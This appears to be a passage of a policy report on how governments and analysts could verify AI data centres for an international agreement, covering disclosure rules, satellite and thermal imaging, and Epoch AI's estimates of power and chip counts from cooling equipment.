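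The proposal did not oblige the department to ask about the location or computing power of a cluster, although the order required companies to report both. It listed topics that the department's questions had to address, but the specific topics, such as training plans, the protection of weights and the results of safety tests, all concerned models. The department could have added questions about clusters. The answers would also have stayed confidential unless the president decided that withholding them harmed national defence.

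President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised its rule. The revocation left in place the legal power to collect the data, which came from the Defense Production Act of 1950. A later president could order similar reports without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps the relevant parts of that act in force. An international agreement would need a more durable legal basis, because a president could cancel reporting required only by executive order at any time.

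### Energy reporting in Europe and China

The European Union already has a register of data centres, which it created to improve their energy efficiency. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires every operator of a data centre with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report to a European database once a year. The first reports were due in September 2024. About 340 H100s use 500 kW, so the scheme covers sites as small as roughly 1/150 of the American threshold.

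Operators give each site's name, owner, municipality and opening date. They also report its floor area, installed IT power, energy and water use, waste heat, renewable energy and data traffic. Installed IT power is the most useful of these to a monitor, because outsiders can only estimate it. Annual energy use would help too, since it shows how heavily the equipment was used. If 100 MW of computing equipment used 613 gigawatt-hours in a year, it drew 70 MW on average.

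The scheme is much weaker on computing power, and no indicator in the regulation counts AI chips. Operators must report the capacity of their servers, but they use a general server benchmark. One permitted method is to look up a value by the part number of the central processor. An operator using that method could report the same capacity for a server with eight H100s as for one with none.

The public sees only totals and averages of what operators report, for each country and for the EU. The Commission can read every entry, and each member state can read those for its own territory, but both must keep data on individual sites confidential. The largest size band is "more than 10 MW", which puts a 12 MW site in the same group as a gigawatt campus. The directive behind the scheme also requires member states to make operators publish information about their own sites, but it exempts trade and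 business secrets.

Some data on individual sites may become public in 2027. On 21 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a rating scheme for individual data centres, and it expects to issue the first labels from 15 August 2027, according to Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council first had two months to examine the proposal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*. Mondaq's *Data Centres* describes a spring draft in which the labels were public and showed how efficiently a site used power and water and where its renewable energy came from. Such labels would help outsiders count sites but not estimate their size, because a 1 MW site and a 500 MW site can have the same power usage effectiveness (PUE). The Commission also plans to propose minimum performance standards in the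 second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

In China, developers of energy-intensive projects submit an energy-saving report to the planning authorities before building, and companies that sell data-centre services need a telecoms licence. Officials therefore learn about large commercial sites early. Some local authorities publish their approvals, which can help foreign analysts find individual projects, but these notices do not amount to a national list.

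### State action against secrecy

American states have started to demand more information than the federal government does. The governors of New York, Louisiana, Nebraska and Texas have acted on data centres, according to National Law Review's *Pennsylvania’s Data Center Executive Order Ties Compliance with State's GRID Requirements* (2026). Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an order on 18 August 2026 that directly addresses secrecy.

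The order forbids state agencies under the governor to use NDAs in connection with data-centre projects, but counties, towns and landowners can still sign them. That exception could be large, since local NDAs are common in Virginia. In its press release, the Pennsylvania Governor's Office (2026) described the order as a ban on NDAs for data-centre projects, without mentioning the exception.

The order also directed the state's environment department to publish a map of all proposed data centres known to it or to the tax office. Robinson's *Executive Order 2026-05 Protecting Pennsylvania Consumers from Data Center Impacts*, a presentation from the governor's office, reports that the map now exists and covers projects that have engaged with the department. It may therefore omit projects whose developers have not yet approached the state.

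From July 2027, data centres operating in Pennsylvania must report to the state every year. Each report must give the site's address, its monthly energy and water use, its peak power in megawatts, and a forecast of the next year's demand. Most unusually, it must also name the parent company of whoever runs the site or uses at least half of its capacity. That could reveal some of the tenants that companies usually conceal, although a landlord might satisfy the wording by naming its own parent company.

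The order does not say whether the public will see these reports. Separately, developers of new sites with a peak demand above 25 MW can sign an agreement with the state in return for quicker permits and a tax exemption. Those who sign must publish yearly reports on energy and water and let the environment department audit them, and breaches lead to automatic fines, according to National Law Review's *Pennsylvania Tightens Permitting Rules for Large Data Centers*. An international inspector would need a similar but broader right to audit. However, the order does not require anyone to report or count chips.

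### Where the records fall short

In *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, Yglesias (2026) reports that he could not find out how many data centres Americans built in 2025. One reason he gives is that the federal government does not really treat "data center" as a regulatory category. He compares charts of the leading states from the Pew Research Center and the Manhattan Institute, which differ. Pew counted data centres, while the Manhattan Institute counted gigawatts and used a looser definition of a planned site.

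The number of data centres a company has depends on how a data centre is defined. Yglesias describes two in Loudoun County, Virginia, that are owned by the same company and separated by a Greek restaurant and a concrete-coating business. Epoch AI's definition would count them as one site because they are close together and share an operator. The EU requires a separate report for each data centre with a different physical location, so they might count as two under its rules. A company could exploit such a rule by building several sites just below a reporting threshold, unless the regulator adds them together.

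Permits also describe what a company intends to build, and plans change. For example, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, and Epoch AI concluded that the phase would take longer than planned. If a government declared less capacity than its companies had permits for, the companies might have built less than they planned. In other places analysts have no permits to compare with a declaration, because local governments differ in what they put online and national rules differ even more.

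A more serious weakness is that governments control these records. Permits are good evidence against a company that hides a site from its own government, but a government that wanted to hide a data centre from a treaty partner could keep it out of public filings by building it on a military base, exempting it from the usual permits or classifying the documents. Monitors can trust records more when several independent offices keep them, because a government would have to remove a site from all of them, though a determined government could do so.

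### Which government can compel an operator

A government can demand permits from anyone who builds on its territory. Foreign companies run many data centres, and their home governments may also be able to demand information about them. International law allows a state to regulate what happens within its borders and, under the nationality principle, what its own companies do abroad.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how much computing the nationality principle could cover. They gathered data on 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion and including some not yet built. They first asked an AI search tool about each of 193 countries, then used ordinary searches and industry databases where it found nothing clear, and checked the entries by hand. Few projects had published chip counts, so they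 used investment as a stand-in for compute.

| Nationality of operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% |
| Host country, other than China | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign | 12% | Almost none |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies thus operated few of the projects, but those projects accounted for nearly half of the investment, and for 56 per cent of the investment in projects described as being for AI. Richardson and colleagues combined the overall share with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. By adding 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, they calculated that American law might reach 76 per cent of global capacity.

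The 54 per cent figure is a rough guide at best. It assumes that none of the projects with unknown operators have American ones; if all of them did, the share would be 93 per cent. But public sources leave out many Chinese data centres, which rarely have American operators, and including them would lower the share. The figure comes from a survey of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of the biggest cloud and internet companies, and does not measure AI chips. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building boom.

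The United States could check other governments' declarations by requiring Amazon and Microsoft to report their data centres abroad and comparing the reports with what the host governments had declared. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required some of this reporting, since it covered the foreign branches of American companies, though perhaps not subsidiaries incorporated abroad.

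However, a legal claim does not guarantee access, because the host country may forbid the operator to answer. Richardson and colleagues expect that governments would have to negotiate over such conflicts. The method also works badly for data centres that Chinese companies run in China, because territory and nationality both put them under Beijing's authority and no other government has a company there that it can order to report.

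## What satellites and aircraft can show

A satellite can photograph a data centre without permission from the operator or the host government. This makes satellites useful for watching sites where no outside government can order the operator to report, such as those that Chinese companies run in China. Arms-control specialists use the term "national technical means" for satellites and other methods a state uses to watch other states without their permission or help. Research groups and companies can now do some of this work too, because they can buy images sharp enough to show the fans on a cooling unit.

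### How to tell a data centre from a warehouse

From above, the main hall of a large data centre and a warehouse both look like big rectangles with flat, often pale roofs, but the equipment outside differs. A warehouse usually has little along its edges except lorries and loading bays. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, because factories and offices may have any one of them.

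Cooling units are boxes with fans on top, placed on the roof or in rows beside the hall. Cooling towers have a few large fans, which are 5.5 metres across at Google's Omaha site, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones, with 24 on each chiller at Abilene. Backup generators are narrow boxes at regular intervals along the walls. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes them from chillers by their exhaust stacks and lack of fans. An American substation is an open grey yard with transformers and steel frames. In China and the UAE the substation is often inside a building, so an analyst may have to look for the cables coming out of it.

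Cooling is the most useful clue because data centres can hardly do without it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) says that large sites can be found because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten note that in the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A site with 10,000 H100e needs about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers beside a building of that size looks unusual. An operator might hide such a site by putting the chips in a much larger building, where cooling towers are common.

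Some data centres lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. A power plant may be miles from the site it supplies, and a substation beside a data hall may serve a neighbouring factory. Analysts also misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and its model then produced an impossible estimate of 1.5 GW for the building.

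### Resolution, price and timing

An image's resolution is the width of ground that each pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 metres. That is enough to show earthworks at Abilene, a site larger than 450 football pitches that fills about 32,000 pixels, but one of Omaha's 5.5-metre fans is smaller than one pixel. At 50 centimetres, the same fan is 11 pixels wide, and an analyst can recognise most of the equipment on a site. Chiller fans one metre across are only two pixels wide, so counting them requires images at 30 centimetres or finer.

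| Source | Resolution | What an analyst can make out | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | Cleared land, new buildings, finished roofs | Too coarse for equipment |
| Commercial satellite | 50 cm | Generators, substations, cooling towers | Price, cloud |
| Sharpest commercial satellites | 30 cm or finer | Number of fans on each chiller | Price, cloud |
| Aircraft and drones | A few centimetres | Small parts, and the sides of buildings | Access to the airspace |

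A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, so researchers buy few of them. Epoch AI's record of Google's Omaha site is based on five images, the latest from 13 May 2026, although land clearing began in November 2021. Sentinel-2 passes over every few days, which helps fill the gaps. Its images can be used to date a new roof to within a week or two in clear weather, but not the arrival of the chillers. In places that are cloudy for much of the year, a monitor may wait a long time for a usable image.

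Old images are cheaper and easier to get than new ones, and Google Earth shows many of them free. An analyst who learns about a site late can still reconstruct when its owner cleared the land and put up each building. A company that keeps quiet for 17 months, as the developer at Boyce did, delays this work but does not prevent it.

Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side. But governments can close their airspace, and those most likely to hide a large site are also the most likely to close it. Epoch AI uses drone video at some American sites to work out when they started running and exactly what equipment they have, though it could not expect to do the same at a Chinese military base.

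### From a county to a building

Epoch AI's discovery of Amazon's site in Mississippi shows how an analyst can get from a vague report to a precise location. The New York Times had alerted Epoch's researchers to Amazon data centres in the state, and they read that some were in Madison County, which covers about 1,900 square kilometres. New commercial images of the whole county would have cost nearly $30,000 even at $15 per square kilometre, so the researchers started with Google Earth.

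Epoch AI noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land in a wide view of the county, then zoomed in and found long buildings that could have been data centres. It compared a sharper image of these buildings with an Amazon data centre it had already identified in Indiana, and counted the site as confirmed because the designs matched. An image from October 2025 also shows the rows of backup generators expected at a data centre.

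The researchers relied largely on knowing the county, the company and what the company's other buildings looked like, and very little on being able to recognise AI data centres in general. Knowing the company's buildings was especially important because Amazon's standard design lacks the external fans that make most data centres recognisable. The builders had also just cleared the land, so the site stood out even in a wide view. A government trying to hide a data centre would announce nothing, and it could avoid a familiar design or use an existing building.

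While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. Large data centres tend to cluster where there is power and cheap land, so the area around a known site is a sensible place to look for others.

### Checking what companies announce

The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with company announcements at Ajman in the UAE. In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre there with 20 halls, and said it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement supports this, because it shows the site's outline and a dark strip that later turned out to be a road.

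On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows large areas where the builders had not finished the foundations, but it was taken 18 days before the announcement, so it is not quite conclusive on its own. An image from 22 August, four months after the announcement, is better evidence because it still shows bare foundations at the eastern end of the main building. Khazna's claim was wrong if "steel structures" meant the frame of the building, though according to the study the company may have meant something narrower.

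The images also cast doubt on Khazna's first schedule, which had the site operating by the third quarter of 2025. Builders were still working on the roof in November 2025. Large data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Counting from the announcement, that would put completion at Ajman between April 2026 and April 2027, a range that includes Khazna's later date of December 2026 for the first phase. A monitor could compare images with a declared opening date to detect a delay of this size long before that date, or to detect a site running ahead of its declared schedule.

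The study's other case is xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. In 2024 regulators offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Aerial photographs commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, showed 35 at the site in spring 2025. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation of the permit terms. After public complaints xAI began to remove turbines, and in July it won approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from 19 October shows 12 turbines.

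Turbines are easy to check from above because they stand outdoors in neat rows, their round exhaust stacks are easy to see, and the permit sets a limit that anyone can compare with the count. According to the study, satellite images would have been sharp enough, though the discovery was made from a plane. The spring count of 35 was enough to show that xAI had too many turbines, but the October count of 12 is weaker evidence because xAI could have had more on other days. Neither picture proves how many turbines were running.

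Analysts also used other records to interpret images of Colossus. The local electricity company had marked two of the site's substations on a Google Earth picture. The study identified a third from its layout and, because it was similar in size to the others, used them to estimate its capacity. The company's announcement of a further 150 MW substation broadly confirmed the estimate. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite images, including the annotations, so the study's agreement with Epoch AI on Colossus is not independent confirmation.

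### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who had published a survey of the data-centre industry the year before, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. They reasoned, in the Federation of American Scientists' summary, that it is difficult to tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are, or how much power they use. According to the study, images can still verify construction and visible equipment and support broad estimates of capacity.

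Counting the chips in a data centre can require information that overhead images don't provide. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an entry on Epoch AI's map that gives a figure of 110,000 Nvidia GB200s in operation at an xAI site. The image showed turbines that looked connected and little construction around them, but the number of chips came partly from Elon Musk's posts. Without those posts, Epoch AI would have had to infer the number from the site's power and the chips xAI was likely to own.

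Heim and Pilz were probably too pessimistic about estimating power at very large sites, because analysts can now estimate a site's power capacity from its cooling equipment. An ordinary photograph still does not show how much of that capacity the operator is using. Heim and Pilz were concerned about computing power spreading to many places, and a good estimate for a few giant campuses does little to address that.

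Ownership and use are even harder to see than chips. A roof looks the same whether the computers under it are training a model, answering users' questions or storing bank records. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, even though Google owns the chips. Analysts have the best chance of learning about the inside before the roof goes on. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that marks on the foundations could reveal how many rows of racks the builder plans to install. Analysts still couldn't be sure from these marks that the racks will hold AI chips.

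### Searching without an address

Confirming a site is easier than finding one, mainly because analysts have far fewer buildings to rule out. Suppose a country has a million large buildings and 20 of them are hidden AI data centres. A computer program that recognised all 20 but wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 51 would be right. If a tip narrowed the search to a county with 1,000 large buildings, the same program would produce about one false alarm, which an analyst could check in an afternoon.

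For governments at least, paying for satellite images is a smaller obstacle than interpreting them. A single set of commercial images of all of China would cost about $144 million at $15 per square kilometre, and a major power could use its own satellites. But the Federation of American Scientists doubts that an analyst could identify even very large data centres without already knowing where to look, because they may look too much like other buildings.

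Researchers have made some progress in automating that judgement. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program by Joshua Clymer, a researcher, recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four below that size, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. They warn that the 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis. A detection rate also leaves out false alarms, which matter more in a search of a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection as still mainly conceptual. Both accounts can be right, because a program that sorts a prepared set of images well may still be of little use for searching a country.

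A monitor can also look for changes in land cover. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov used free Sentinel-2 data to measure how much plant cover construction had removed. The method uses an index that compares red with near-infrared light, which healthy leaves reflect strongly, and controls for the season so that winter plant loss is not counted as clearing. A monitor could apply such a measure to a whole country to find new clearings. But Janosov began with known data centres, and a monitor without known locations would also pick up new housing estates and warehouses. The method would also miss chips installed in an old factory.

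An aluminium smelter already has a huge power supply, so its substation would arouse no suspicion if the smelter were secretly turned into a data centre. Scher and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that inspectors might visit every smelter to check for this. Baker and colleagues think that images help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states report about nuclear sites and to plan its visits, as Wasil and colleagues note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

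### Heat

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm objects give off day and night. They could fill one gap in ordinary images by indicating whether a finished hall is running, since a hall that stays cold probably is not. Wasil and colleagues called infrared particularly promising for finding concealed data centres because the heat of the chips is difficult to mask.

Until recently the main difficulty was low resolution. Thermal images from Landsat, an American government satellite programme, have pixels about 100 metres wide, so a large data hall may fill only a few of them. That can still be enough to detect its heat when the location is known. Journalists working with the Pulitzer Center used 25 years of satellite images to show that a data centre in Pando, Uruguay, had created a patch of warmer ground. Some of that warmth could come from roofs and paving, which heat up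 in the sun regardless of the activity inside.

The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a satellite with a thermal resolution of 3.5 metres, on 30 March 2026. More than 800 of its pixels fit into one of Landsat's, which should be enough to tell one hall on a campus from another. SatVu tells investors in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that it can see when a site starts running, often days or weeks before any announcement, and when only one building on a campus is drawing power. The Federation of American Scientists also expects roofs, chillers and substations to show useful signs of heat at this resolution, but leaves the testing to future research.

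SatVu, which sells the images, overstates some of its claims. It promises a continuous audit "regardless of weather", but thick cloud blocks infrared light, and a single satellite cannot watch a site continuously. DataCentreNews UK reports that the company hopes for up to 20 passes a day, but only with a future group of satellites.

SatVu's best-known example is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, took the picture before its camera failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. Space.com reported the result in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The picture is good evidence that a satellite can see a large computing site at work. The method's main weakness is that bitcoin machines and AI chips give off the same kind of heat, so a monitor who found a site this way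 would still need to find out what was inside. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW.

An operator can't eliminate a data centre's heat but may be able to dilute it in the sea. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimated how much the water would warm if a state put the equivalent of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Such a site might give off 200 MW of heat. They divided this by the heat capacity of the water flowing past each second, assuming that the site is 100 metres wide and that the warm water mixes through the top 10 metres of the sea. A current of 0.17 metres per second would then keep the warming to 0.3 °C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster, so a thermal satellite would probably not detect the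 warming.

A data centre would be hard to hide in still water. In a lake with a current of only half a centimetre per second, the paper estimates that a 150 MW site would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, even if the site were 300 metres wide and the heat mixed through 35 metres of water. In summer, when only the top 10 metres mix, the estimate rises to 2.4 °C. HotSat-2 would be less useful than its resolution suggests, because it records shorter infrared wavelengths than the two that scientists compare to correct sea temperatures for moisture in the air. The satellites that record those two wavelengths produce much coarser images.

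### Radar

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and build an image from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. This makes them well suited to following construction in places where ordinary images are often useless. Like cameras, they show the shape of a site but not what its computers are doing. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar among the methods whose value for tracking data centres researchers have yet to assess.

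Microwaves do not reach the seabed either, so radar would miss an underwater data centre once it was in place. Teague and colleagues think radar could instead detect the ships that build it. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables that a large site would need. Ships broadcast their positions by radio, and a monitor can compare those broadcasts with radar images to find a ship that has switched off its transmitter. Analysts already do this to enforce sanctions and fishing rules. It would not help if the state had laid its cable before the agreement began, or had passed the work off as an ordinary commercial job. But the hardware used for large training runs needs frequent repairs, so ships would probably have to keep returning to the site.

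## Estimating a site's power and chips from outside

Once analysts have found a data centre and identified its cooling units, they still have to estimate how much computing the units serve. Epoch AI has published its method for doing this, which is to estimate power from the cooling equipment, then the number of chips from the power, then compute from the chips. Each step adds an assumption, and the assumptions about chips are the hardest to check from outside.

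### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI's method comes down to four formulas:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE
- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
- H100e = number of chips × speed per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

A cooling unit's capacity is the heat it can remove, in megawatts. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's type, floor area, and number and size of fans predict its capacity well. The cooling overhead, which is the ratio of a site's cooling capacity to its IT power, lies between 1 and the peak PUE.

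Power per chip means the maximum power of the chip alone. The server overhead adds the ordinary processors, memory and network parts in the same server, and the IT overhead adds the switches and other equipment that servers share. For Nvidia's GB200 rack, the two overheads together multiply chip power by 1.74. A 1,200-watt chip therefore accounts for 2,088 watts of IT power, and a rack of 72 chips for about 150 kilowatts.

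An analyst who estimates that a site has 100 MW of IT power and believes it is full of these racks can divide that power by 2,088 watts per chip to get about 48,000 chips. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, the site holds about 121,000 H100e. Epoch AI evidently uses the same speed, since it counts 110,000 GB200 processors at Colossus 2 as 278,000 H100e. The whole facility would need 120 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 140 MW at 1.4. Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying the power of the chips alone by 2.5, which gives 144 MW here.

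Analysts can easily overstate a chip's speed because Nvidia usually advertises a figure that assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. The shortcut doubles the figure but does not apply to most training, so Epoch AI halves it. An analyst who forgot to halve the figure for the chips in the example would report 242,000 H100e.

Epoch AI rarely knows which chips a site contains. It usually infers the type from its estimates of which companies own which chips, assuming that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of two generations of TPU. This reasoning could be circular, because some of the ownership estimates come from Epoch AI's own data-centre studies. Epoch AI says it uses only ownership data independent of those studies for this step.

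Epoch AI's margin of error is a factor of 1.4 at 80 per cent confidence, so the 100 MW site could have between 71 and 140 MW. That means 34,000 to 67,000 chips, or 86,000 to 169,000 H100e. The true value will lie outside these ranges one time in five. The calculation also assumes that the analyst has identified the chip correctly.

### How the method has performed

At Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans. Its model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW a tower. The water flow in the permit converts to 212 MW, so the error was less than 1 per cent. Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity of only one other site, and its estimate there was also almost exactly right.

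For other sites, Epoch AI had to compare its model with less direct evidence, such as power estimated from the number of chips. The model's predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of these reference values. The model is probably less accurate than that range suggests, because Epoch AI adjusted it using the same values after an earlier version made larger errors. The specifications of cooling products suggest that a unit's real capacity could be between half and twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that satellite images don't show fan speed.

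The factor of 1.4 is the safer guide because it allows for larger errors than those in the comparison. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* reports that in early 2026 Epoch AI expected the true value to lie between 66 and 150 per cent of its estimate, with the same 80 per cent confidence.

An analyst can reduce the error by combining several kinds of evidence. Epoch AI has six estimates of the total power of each building at Abilene, some from direct reports and some from its cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for the first Colossus site ranged more widely, from about 200 to 500 MW, and notes that this fits the published 300 MW. A range that wide would fit almost any plausible figure, so the agreement is weak evidence for the method.

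Colossus 2 provided a better test, because analysts counted the equipment before the company published its figures. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers there, with a capacity of roughly 200 MW, and calculated that they could serve about 110,000 GB200 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, later told investors in a filing that its first cluster at the site had about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW of "compute power". SemiAnalysis may have had other information about xAI's plans, but the number of chillers was enough to support its power estimate.

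The method can give a badly wrong estimate when the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove much more heat per fan because they evaporate water. The resulting estimate was 1.5 GW, and Epoch AI caught the mistake because no building of that size could use so much power. It might have missed the same mistake if the estimate had been plausible.

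Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which lack visible fans, so analysts need permits, company statements or other evidence to estimate their power. This gap is serious because Amazon owns some of the world's largest AI data centres.

### Why power does not determine compute

A site's compute would be uncertain even if its power were known exactly, because some chips perform far more computation per watt than others. The table shows Epoch AI's figures for seven sites between August and November 2026. Several of the figures come from *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to Epoch AI's database.

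| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, US | Google TPU v7 | 210 | 293,000 | 1,400 |
| Stargate Abilene, US | Nvidia B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2, US | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, US | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Bayin Ulanqab, China | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
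| Huawei Horinger, China | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Huawei Wuhu, China | Several Huawei types and Nvidia H20 | 197 | 53,000 | 270 |

Colossus 2 had 5.6 times as much power as Horinger in these figures but nearly 14 times as much compute, so it had about 2.5 times as much compute per megawatt. Colossus 2 has since grown, but this ratio has barely changed. Epoch AI estimates that the average chip at Colossus 2 is 3.5 times as fast as the average chip at Horinger and uses 1.4 times as much power. An analyst who assumed that Horinger had Nvidia's latest chips would estimate its compute at about 200,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

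The comparison may still favour Huawei. H100e can be based on a chip's 8-bit speed for either whole numbers or decimals, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training uses 8-bit decimals. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the Ascend 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit decimals, so its 8-bit speed is for whole numbers.

An estimate of a site's compute can depend heavily on a guess about its chips. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of the Wuhu site's compute from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e but changed its power estimate by only 1 per cent. It had concluded that the site held a mix of chips, including about 84,000 of the H20, a slow chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. The revision was larger than the usual error in the power estimate, and a better satellite image would not have prevented it.

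A state could exceed a limit on compute by replacing old chips with faster ones at a site it had already declared. If the new equipment used no more power in total, the operator would not need extra cooling units, and the site could look the same from above. A monitor would need sales records, shipping data or an inspection to detect the change.

### Horinger and other sites in China

China's government and companies publish relatively little about individual AI data centres, so Huawei's Horinger campus is a useful test of how much the method can establish with little disclosure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses seven high-resolution images, the cooling model, some company disclosures, and estimates of which chips were available to Huawei. Land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony. Buildings in the west and south of the campus later had enough cooling for AI chips, but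 those in the north did not.

Epoch AI looked for signs that each building was running. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan can leave coloured marks in the picture. Epoch AI saw such marks on Building 1 in June 2025 and vapour above some of its cooling towers the following March. Building 4 had its cooling towers by then but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it as operational until May. By August three buildings were running. A local government notice about another building's completion in September helped Epoch AI predict that it would open in December.

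The four buildings have a combined capacity of 286 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, which summarises Epoch AI's study. Epoch AI multiplied this by 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger district, and expects about 216 MW of IT power once all four buildings are open. If Huawei has filled all its racks, the three buildings now running would hold about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

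Epoch AI checked its estimate of 216 MW of IT power against the site's substation, which can supply 304 MW, and its backup generators, which can supply 230 MW. With overheads, the facility would need 259 to 302 MW, which is between the two. The check supports the power estimate but gives no information about the chips. Epoch AI used Huawei's sales to estimate that the site has roughly 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

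Chinese officials publish totals for whole districts, but these are hard to use. The Horinger district has 62 data-centre projects at various stages and 146,000 petaflops of capacity used mainly for AI, according to official figures in ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). A petaflop here means 10¹⁵ operations per second. The total is about 74,000 H100e if officials counted in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 148,000 H100e if they counted in 16-bit. The 16-bit reading fits Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus better, because the 8-bit total is smaller than that campus alone, while the 16-bit total leaves room for the district's other data centres.

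Announcements of new Chinese sites can be as misleading as American ones. In August 2026 the energy company Envision announced that it had completed the world's largest single-site AI computing facility, at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. The facility was designed to deliver a million petaflops and support up to a million AI chips, according to China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Even in 8-bit arithmetic, a million petaflops would be about 505,000 H100e. Epoch AI counted only 48,000 H100e operating there on 1 November, on 118 MW of power.

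SemiAnalysis analysts visited the site in September and reported that Envision had built the first 120 MW of a planned 800 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. A million chips sharing 800 MW would get 800 watts each, little more than half of what the average chip at Horinger needs, including overheads. The full campus could therefore run a million chips only if they used much less power than Huawei's. The site has no conventional central chiller plants, so an analyst who looked only for chillers could underestimate its power.

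A large building with plenty of cooling may also not have its chips yet. Tom's Hardware reported that China can put up a 1 GW building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it, and that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in the previous year. At Horinger's average power per chip, filling 1 GW would take about 660,000 chips, or four fifths of that year's shipments. Analysts can therefore use production figures to correct compute estimates that rely too heavily on building size.

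Epoch AI had less information about Bayin Ulanqab, a campus built by the data-centre company VNET. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists no company disclosures among the inputs to its timeline of power and compute. In October 2026 Epoch AI changed the listed owner of the chips from VNET to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and marked ByteDance's ownership as speculative.

### What a company's own figures add

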